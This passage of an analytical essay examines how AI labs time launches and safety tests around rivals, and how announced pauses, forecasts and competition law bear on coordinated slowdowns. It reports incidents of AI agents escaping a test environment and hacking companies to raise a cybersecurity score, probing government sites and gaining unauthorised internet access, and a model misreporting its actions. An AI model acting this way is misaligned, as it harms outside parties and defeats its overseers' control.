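| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google's conference the next day (alleged) | Earlier (alleged) | One week for tests of catastrophic risk | No reported change |
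| Anthropic's reasoning models, late 2024 | OpenAI's success with its own | No reported change | No reported change | Anthropic reassigned researchers |
| OpenAI after DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | R1's launch | Altman promised earlier releases | No reported change | No reported change |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Gemini 3's launch | Perhaps one to three weeks earlier (OpenAI disputes this) | No reported change | OpenAI moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT |

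### ChatGPT and a rumour about Anthropic

The clearest and oldest case of a lab acting on an expected launch is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. In June 2026, Reuters published an account of ChatGPT's origins, carried by Inside Retail and based on four people familiar with the matter. In 2022, OpenAI had a team working on a "super-assistant", while its co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. At one point, officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

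In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. He told staff to prepare one as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI had a firm plan to launch its chatbot then, the rumours brought the launch forward by about three and a half months.

Anthropic did have a chatbot, as rumoured, but was not about to launch it. It had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research, and it launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT. OpenAI can't have been reacting to Anthropic's launch, so this is the kind of false alarm that a study of release dates would need. ChatGPT's success may even have led Anthropic to launch Claude sooner, in which case OpenAI's response to the rumour helped make it come true.

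Earlier accounts give other reasons for the decision to release ChatGPT. According to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised tools. It returned to the chatbot in November because those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion were attracting attention. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told CNBC that executives spent a whole meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT at all (OODA Loop, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*). Some employees doubted that it would succeed, and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had already flopped, according to a column reprinted in the Khaleej Times.

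These accounts are compatible if the rumour settled a debate that had begun for other reasons. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* also mentions both motives, reporting that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market and to see how people would use the product. Some of his staff worried that it was unfinished. The Reuters sources spoke more than three years later, when the two companies were openly hostile, and may have overstated Anthropic's part.

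If the Reuters account is right, a lab will launch months earlier because of what it expects a rival to do. A public forecast could have the same effect if a lab believed it. But OpenAI seems to have heard the rumour privately, and none of these accounts mentions a market price, a ranking or a press leak, so labs may hear rumours about rivals without any public forecast.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

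OpenAI presented GPT-4o on Monday 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Fortune (2024) reported that guessing what OpenAI would launch had become a "parlor game" in Silicon Valley. An unknown chatbot that seemed to match GPT-4 had appeared on a benchmarking website, and Altman had joked about it online. On the Friday before the launch, OpenAI said it was not about to release GPT-5 or a search engine. Google's share price rose slightly on the news, so some investors had evidently believed a wrong forecast of a launch that would threaten Google.

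Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and Altman, alleges that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in the year. It claims that Altman learned Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May and ordered GPT-4o launched the day before. If this is true, OpenAI moved its launch forward because of an event Google had scheduled but not yet held, much as Miramax moved *Gangs of New York* ahead of a competing film.

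The allegation is weak evidence by itself. The lawyers who made it want to show that OpenAI was reckless, and the complaint has footnotes for many of its claims but not this one. The complaint also doesn't give the original launch date. Altman could have picked 13 May over another day that month to take attention from Google, or he could have moved the launch by half a year, and these would have had very different effects on safety.

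There is better evidence that OpenAI rushed its safety tests. In July 2024 a Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cited three people who said that the safety team felt pressured to finish in time for a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The team was using a new procedure to test for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. The article doesn't say that Google was the reason for the date.

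A member of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough. In April he had arranged with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would keep the launch date but release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time for the process in future.

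The fallback plan made the fixed date less dangerous only if a week was long enough for the tests to find a problem. It also put the advisers who had to interpret the results under strain, because they knew in advance that they would have little time. Employees had expected the model to pass, but some still objected to treating the new procedure as an afterthought. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was too risky and hadn't been tested enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024).

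The complaint goes further, claiming that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. However, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says that more than 100 outside testers tried to make successive versions of the model misbehave between early March and late June 2024. So some testing began about ten weeks before the launch. It continued for about six weeks afterwards, perhaps partly because OpenAI had held back some audio and video features for further safety work. The single week covered the tests for catastrophic risk, where rushing would matter most.

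### Reactions to launches that had already happened

Google's response to ChatGPT is the most famous example of a lab hurrying to catch up. Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 and announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, almost ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the next day, so Google may also have wanted to announce first. Bard's first public demonstration included a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope.

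It is less clear how much earlier Google launched than it otherwise would have. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the product still had many problems when ChatGPT came out. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, which was roughly on its original schedule if he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, or a few months early if he was counting from Bard's.

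Altman was more explicit after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later he wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. He was publicly saying that a rival's launch had changed his company's schedule, but he didn't say which releases would move or by how much. OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, but Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1's launch, that it was about two weeks away. The post may have referred to later products, or he may have wanted to reassure investors alarmed by R1.

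Launches have also changed what labs work on. Three people told Reuters that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers to reasoning models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. In late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its coding tool Codex after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code.

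Changes like these probably affect the speed of development more than moving a launch by a week does. They also depend on information that a launch provides and a forecast usually doesn't. Anyone could try OpenAI's reasoning models and see that the approach worked, whereas Anthropic would have learned only their timing from a contract on their release date.

### GPT-5.2 and the code red

The best-documented case of a disputed launch date is that of GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It soon led most of Arena's rankings, but not the one for coding, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". The Information first reported the memo, and sources confirmed it to Bloomberg for *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

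In the memo, Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. According to Goldman, he also said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that the model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests.

Later that week, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2's release from late December to 9 December in response to Gemini 3. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* repeated the report and warned that the date might slip because of bugs or overloaded servers. OpenAI launched the model on 11 December, two days after the reported date and 23 days after Gemini 3 launched.

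OpenAI's executives denied that they had rushed GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, then head of applications, told reporters the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, also quotes her as saying OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Max Schwarzer, who led the team for the later stages of training, said OpenAI had discussed that specific week "many months ago", according to VentureBeat.

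Some evidence supports them. OpenAI said that business customers, including Notion, Box and Zoom, had been trying the model for several weeks, and Kahn concluded that OpenAI had finished it before Altman sent his memo. The customers may have had an earlier version, but the model must at least have been well advanced. It came out only four weeks after GPT-5.1, and in Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), Simo gave another reason for the quick succession, saying that OpenAI works on several models at once.

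None of this rules out a change of date, because a lab can bring forward the launch of a model it has been building for months. Only Schwarzer's statement conflicts with The Verge's report, and he said only that OpenAI had talked about that week, which may have been one of several options. In the memo, Altman told staff on 1 December to expect the model the following week, so any change must have come by then, at most 13 days after Gemini 3's launch.

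The change was probably small. A launch between 21 and 31 December would have been 10 to 20 days later than the actual one. But labs seldom launch over the holidays, so OpenAI may have been aiming for the week of 15 December, in which case it launched only about a week early.

Simo had a motive not to say that OpenAI had hurried, because the company was facing several lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users, including one filed on the day of the launch. The anonymous sources had motives too, and may have included people who had lost an argument. TechCrunch mentions reports that some employees had asked to postpone the release, though they might have wanted a better product rather than more safety tests. No one has shown that OpenAI shortened the safety testing of GPT-5.2.

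The code red had mixed effects on development. ChatGPT got more staff and computing power, but Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman paused work on the Sora 2 video app and on artificial general intelligence, the company's long-term goal of AI that can do most human work. If that is accurate, fear of a rival sped up improvements to a product but slowed some of the research that people worried about the race most want slowed.

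Altman's memo was a response to the launch of Gemini 3. It came almost two weeks afterward, when OpenAI could test the model and measure any loss of users. He could have acted earlier, on forecasts of the launch. Traders had put about $10 million into two Polymarket contracts on when Gemini 3 would come out, so OpenAI had weeks of public prices to look at. OpenAI did launch GPT-5.1 less than a week before Gemini 3, which is consistent with preemption, but no account from inside the company appears to link the two launches.

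Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. He had overestimated the threat even though his own staff could use the model. A lab would presumably find it even harder to judge the threat from a model it knew only from leaks.

In the same report, The Verge said more generally that OpenAI's release dates often shift after rivals' announcements and leaks. If leaks do have this effect, OpenAI reacts to at least some launches before they happen. The Verge's claim is the most direct statement by any journalist that release forecasts move launch dates. But it is a generalisation from unnamed sources, and it doesn't show how often the dates move, how far, or whether they move earlier or later.

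### Asking the bankers

In 2026, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also pressed their financial advisers for information about each other's plans to sell shares to the public, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Some banks were working for both companies and set up internal barriers to stop leaks.

OpenAI had told some investors it aimed to go public as early as September, but Anthropic filed first. Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the legal requirements for a public company in time. Three people said he told her to find a way or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Another said the leadership had since agreed on the timing, and Altman told CNBC he didn't want to rush.

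A stock-market listing differs from an AI release, and a rushed one endangers investors more than the public. But the episode shows that the people who run these labs want advance information about a rival and will ask for it privately. This fits the view that a public forecast matters less to them than to an outsider. A forecast could become important, though, if they lost their private sources, for example because a bank had started to keep its teams apart.

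### How long labs test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarise the report. One current tester called the change "reckless". According to the complaint in the Carrier case, another person told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

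An invented example shows how much a shorter test could miss. If testers have a 5% chance each week of discovering a particular dangerous capability, they have a 74% chance of finding it in six months. If automated tests let them work five times as fast, they have a 23% chance of finding it in one week. Automation can therefore make up for some of the lost time, but in this example testing would have to be 26 times as fast to make up for all of it.

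The comparison with GPT-4 is also somewhat unfair because GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, whereas labs now release improvements in smaller steps. A small step may need less testing because testers already know the previous model well. Frequent launches don't force a lab to test quickly, though, because it can test several models at once if it has enough testers.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson didn't deny it and referred the newsletter to the company's newly updated safety framework. The reports attribute the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, but they don't link any particular cut to an expected launch. OpenAI might have shortened its tests because it was always competing, whether or not it had any idea when its rivals would launch next.

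Former OpenAI insiders have since testified about the company's safety reviews in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to press reports quoted in the Carrier complaint, Helen Toner, a former board member, said Altman had launched GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board, and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said he had lied to her about a model's safety review.

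A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, so this testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation. But Toner was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. So does Musk, who warned the court of a "race to the bottom". The court also had little reason to examine why OpenAI had skipped a review. The judge said that it was "not a trial on the safety of AI", The Mendocino Voice reported, and limited the lawyers to whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Neither Toner nor Murati blamed a rival's launch in the testimony quoted in the complaint.

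Tests can still stop a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become worse at accurately reporting what it had done and at staying within the task a user had authorised. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*), but that mid-range model put less pressure on OpenAI than a new flagship would have.

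### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Labs have also written rivals' conduct into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. It allows OpenAI to lower these requirements if another lab develops or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that lower requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. An expected launch can't meet the first condition, however likely forecasters think it is. A model that the rival has built but not released could meet it, though OpenAI would need much better evidence than a leak or a market price.

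Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to leave more room for forecasts. In the versions in force in 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Because the footnote covered rivals about to pass that level, a credible forecast of a rival's progress could in principle have triggered it, though a forecast of the launch date alone would not have been enough.

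In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Suppose Anthropic thinks it is four months ahead and that the risk is high enough to justify a delay. If a new estimate then convinces it that a rival has caught up, the promise no longer applies, even though the risk is the same. A single benchmark point can change public estimates of a lead by four months, so they would be a poor basis for this decision. Anthropic would have to rely on knowledge of unreleased models, which it has only for its own.

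Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser condition. It says that Google's adoption of the framework's protections may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones, because some protections do little good if only one company has them. This condition depends on how well rivals protect their models, and a release forecast contains almost no information about that.

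All three policies concern which safeguards a model needs, and a lab can hurry without invoking any of these clauses. OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into one week, but it completed them and, by its own account, followed its procedure. A lab could compress its tests in the same way to launch before a rival, and it would not have to disclose that reason.

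## Announced delays, published forecasts and coordination

Public news about rivals can also give a lab a reason to wait. If a lab believes its closest rival has paused, it can spend longer on its own safety work without losing ground. Labs held back models or training several times in 2026, sometimes because the US government told them to and sometimes by choice. A delay at one lab can spread to others only if they hear of it in time and believe it.

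### Delays the US government imposed or requested

In June, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 under a US order, three days after announcing it. The Next Web counted the shutdown among Anthropic's reversals over the previous six months, when the company had also weakened its safety pledge and called for a coordinated slowdown. The government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released as a preview on 26 June and launched in the second week of July. Anthropic restored its model on 1 July, so in the last days of June the government was holding up a flagship model from each lab.

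These delays didn't require the labs to trust each other, because a government order binds a lab whatever its rivals do, and any customer can check whether a model is available. But both delays applied to finished models, and there is no evidence that either lab had to stop training its next one.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook even Sam Altman, who said OpenAI might have to pace its development to give society time to adapt.

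A week later, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories on its website. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. It did not ask any lab to stop, and it said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the count had passed 1,200 by the next day.

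John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. Suppose the leaders of two labs would both like to slow down, but each thinks the other wouldn't, so both keep racing. A public statement signed by senior people from both labs corrects that mistake, and each lab can be sure the other has read it. A forecast of a launch date can't do this because it doesn't show what a rival would prefer.

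Some people in the industry credited the statement with the pauses that followed. But OpenAI says it stopped some of its research immediately after the Hugging Face breach, before the statement came out. The statement may have made it easier to prolong the slowdown or to talk about it publicly.

### August: two labs slow down

OpenAI announced one of its delays in advance. On 7 August it said it was slowing the release of Astra because the model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It had already informed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders didn't know the original release date, so they couldn't tell how long the delay was. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached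 the critical level.

By 30 July, according to Axios, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and restarted ten days later. OpenAI also disclosed a lasting overhead from its new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

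Four days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described the two labs as publicly diverging. Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

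The pause lasted several weeks between late July and 1 September, so it was almost certainly in effect on 14 August. Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since the pause covered only some training environments, but a rival relying on public information in mid-August would have thought Anthropic was moving faster than it was. Such errors threaten a slowdown, because a lab that thinks its rival is still racing has less reason to hold back.

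Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features for a while. Such steps are more convincing than a promise because they are expensive, but rivals still had to take Anthropic's word that they happened.

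A shared problem could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, without OpenAI's pause having prompted Anthropic's. Both labs had incidents in July in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Anthropic's pause followed its own incidents. Neither lab held back its launches in response, and both released new models in the first week of September.

### The September pause

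Siddiqui (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 11 September 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that, at a staff meeting, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A training pause can free up chips to serve customers, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a lab is pausing out of caution or because it is short of chips.

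That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for labs to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up.

OpenAI's second pause became public around 25 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press article published by KQED, reported that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that outsiders couldn't check.

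Later accounts differ from this one. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. If so, it began around 20 September, five days before the public heard of it.

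OpenAI didn't disclose that it had resumed until 23 October, and this lag matters more. A rival that stopped training on 25 September and waited to hear that OpenAI had started again would have stayed stopped for 28 days, while OpenAI stayed stopped for only six. A lab that expects to learn of a restart three weeks late has a good reason not to match a pause.

OpenAI also kept launching models while training was paused. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and if the pause began on the 20th, the releases of GPT-6 Sol and Luna also fell within it. Anyone judging OpenAI's pace by its launches would have thought it was speeding up.

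The outside checks at OpenAI covered its security but were incomplete. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

### Two essays on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic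 would extend it if necessary.

When the public learned of this delay, at least a month of it remained, so a rival could respond before it ended. But outsiders couldn't verify that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about it asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would be well placed to check whether the delay was real.

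Even a real delay may not slow AI much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. A less prominent promise in Dario's essay, that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help improve future models, could have a larger effect. In Lifland's model, if labs did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. His figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that the announced length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it slows development.

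Amodei also explained the delay's downside. He wrote that US labs are close to one another and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% of a twelve-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead, and almost half of a three-month lead, which is Raschka's estimate for the best Chinese open-weight model. Public estimates of how far behind a rival is can therefore affect whether a delay looks acceptable or reckless.

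OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, came out on the same day. It proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and requiring labs to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on these limits. The coverage mentions no delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

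The limits would need a common measure. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. An evaluator could measure an unreleased model's perplexity without learning how the lab built the model. However, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving how well it predicts text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

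### What rivals knew and what they did

| Delay | In effect | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of Astra | 7 August to 3 September | 7 August, in advance |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | July or August | By 30 July that training had paused; its length and scope on 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | 18 August, during the hold |
| Anthropic's pause of some training | Several weeks, following incidents in late July | About 1 September, afterwards |
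| OpenAI's second training pause | About 20 September to 1 October | About 25 September; the end on 23 October |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November to January or later | 30 November, during the delay |

No lab is known to have slowed its training because another lab had. The best candidate is Anthropic's November delay, which came two months after OpenAI's second pause, but Amodei gave other reasons for it. Meta launched Muse Wonder and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro after OpenAI's September pause. Rivals had only a few days to respond to the November essays before early December, so their response is still unknown.

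Public disclosure seems to have spread certain practices more than delays. Within a few weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported building monitoring systems that can stop a misbehaving agent, and both brought in METR to review their incidents. Amodei describes one way this could happen. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in this account of his company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect is real but points out that Anthropic's lead pushes other labs to race faster in the same way.

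Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Outsiders could neither predict nor verify the pauses of August and September.

### What competition law allows

Labs could solve the problem of late news by sharing their plans privately, but this could be illegal. When Anthropic called for coordinated pacing in September, it asked first that the mechanism be "lawful".

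In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two labs that agreed to hold back their models would look a lot like a cartel restricting output. Good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was bad for the public.

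The European Union has punished companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. EU law does allow an agreement if its benefits outweigh the harm to competition and consumers get a fair share of those benefits. Labs that agreed to hold back AI to prevent a catastrophe would have a far better argument than carmakers trying to save money, but they would be taking a legal risk until a court or regulator accepted it.

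Companies can also break competition law without agreeing on anything. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to break it, because the law presumes that companies act on what they learn there. American courts usually weigh the effects of an information exchange case by case. In both the EU and the US, it is legally riskier to exchange future plans than past facts, and to exchange information privately than publicly.

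A lab that decides on its own to delay a model and announces the delay publicly therefore faces much less legal risk. But a public statement can still get a company into legal trouble if it is really an offer to a competitor. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon booklets for newspapers, told analysts on a conference call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The US Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. In 2016 fourteen container-shipping companies promised the European Commission that they would change how they announced price increases, after the Commission raised concerns that the announcements let them coordinate prices.

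"We will delay our next training run until January" announces a company's own decision, and Amodei calls Anthropic's steps voluntary and unilateral. "We will delay until March if OpenAI does the same" is closer to the Valassis call, though it is more useful to a lab that is afraid to stop alone. A private deal to pause would carry the greatest legal risk. US law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition, so the July statement's appeal to Washington was legally safer as well as politically sensible.

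### What public forecasts can add lawfully

Newspapers and prediction markets don't compete with the labs, and a lab that reads their forecasts makes no agreement with anyone. OpenAI can therefore look up a forecast of when Google will launch its next model, although its executives would be unwise to ask Google's executives. Labs would lose this protection if they used the forecaster as a go-between. If two labs gave an analyst their schedules, knowing that each would see the other's, they could be exchanging plans just as if they had met.

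Public forecasts can thus lawfully give labs some of the information they can't exchange in private, but they can't commit a rival to a delay. Even if a market price implies a 70% chance that a rival will delay its next training run, a lab has no assurance, because the rival can change its mind without penalty. A forecast detailed enough to reveal a rival's training schedule would probably rely on confidential information, which the rival and the market's rules forbid insiders to use.

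An evaluator's report is more promising. If METR published the dates on which a lab stopped and restarted its largest training run, the report would describe past events and be available to anyone, both of which would help under competition law. A lab reading it would still have to decide for itself how to respond.

### AI 2027 and the charge of self-fulfilment

The sharpest public dispute over whether forecasts speed up the race is about *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others. In it, a fictional American lab automates its own research during 2027, with a Chinese rival about two months behind. The lab then finds signs that its AI is working against it. In one ending the lab continues, partly because the rival is so close, and the AI eventually kills everyone, while in the other the lab slows down and humanity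 survives.

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, was among the critics who thought *AI 2027* could help bring about what it warned of. She argued that it made frightening outcomes look unavoidable and obscured its main assumptions and the points at which people could act. If she is right, the scenario works like the expectation of war in Merton's example. Politicians who believe a rival is two months behind will oppose any delay, investors who believe AI will soon do all research will put more money into AI, and people who see no alternative won't look for one.

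Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote on the scenario's website that they were aiming for accuracy, and that the scenario was not a recommendation or exhortation. They invited readers to argue with it, and the second ending shows that they didn't think the outcome was fixed. They have since argued openly for a slowdown. In his reply to Amodei, Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. He thinks the United States should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

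The history of the labs gives the critics some support. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, might have done more than anyone else to accelerate AI by getting people interested and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but the 2015 email is hard to dismiss. The belief that AI was coming and that a rival would build it contributed to the creation of a new competitor, which affected AI development far more than moving a launch by a week would.

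Neither example involves a dated forecast, though. People had many other reasons to invest in AI, and those reasons became much stronger once ChatGPT had millions of users.

The best evidence on the other side comes from 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* opens with the leading companies' forecast that they could be close to automating AI research, and gives this as the reason to prepare for a slowdown. Amodei's September essay follows the same reasoning. In both cases, people who expected rapid progress asked for it to be slower. But they work at the labs and had seen the progress themselves, so they may have reached that view without *AI 2027* or any other public forecast.

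US Vice President JD Vance's reaction to *AI 2027* supports both sides. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it, and he took the risks seriously enough to suggest that the Pope could help lead a response. But when asked about a pause, he worried that China wouldn't take one and that Americans would end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He could have heard this argument for racing from many other people in Washington, so, as with the forecasts of Soviet missiles, nobody can say how much difference the published estimate made.

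If the events in *AI 2027* come true, this won't prove Huang right, because the forecast may have predicted them without causing them. Forecasters can more easily act on her point about presentation by putting their assumptions first, giving a range of dates, and showing which decisions would change the outcome. This would keep most of the warning and make the outcome look less inevitable.

### The case for publishing warnings

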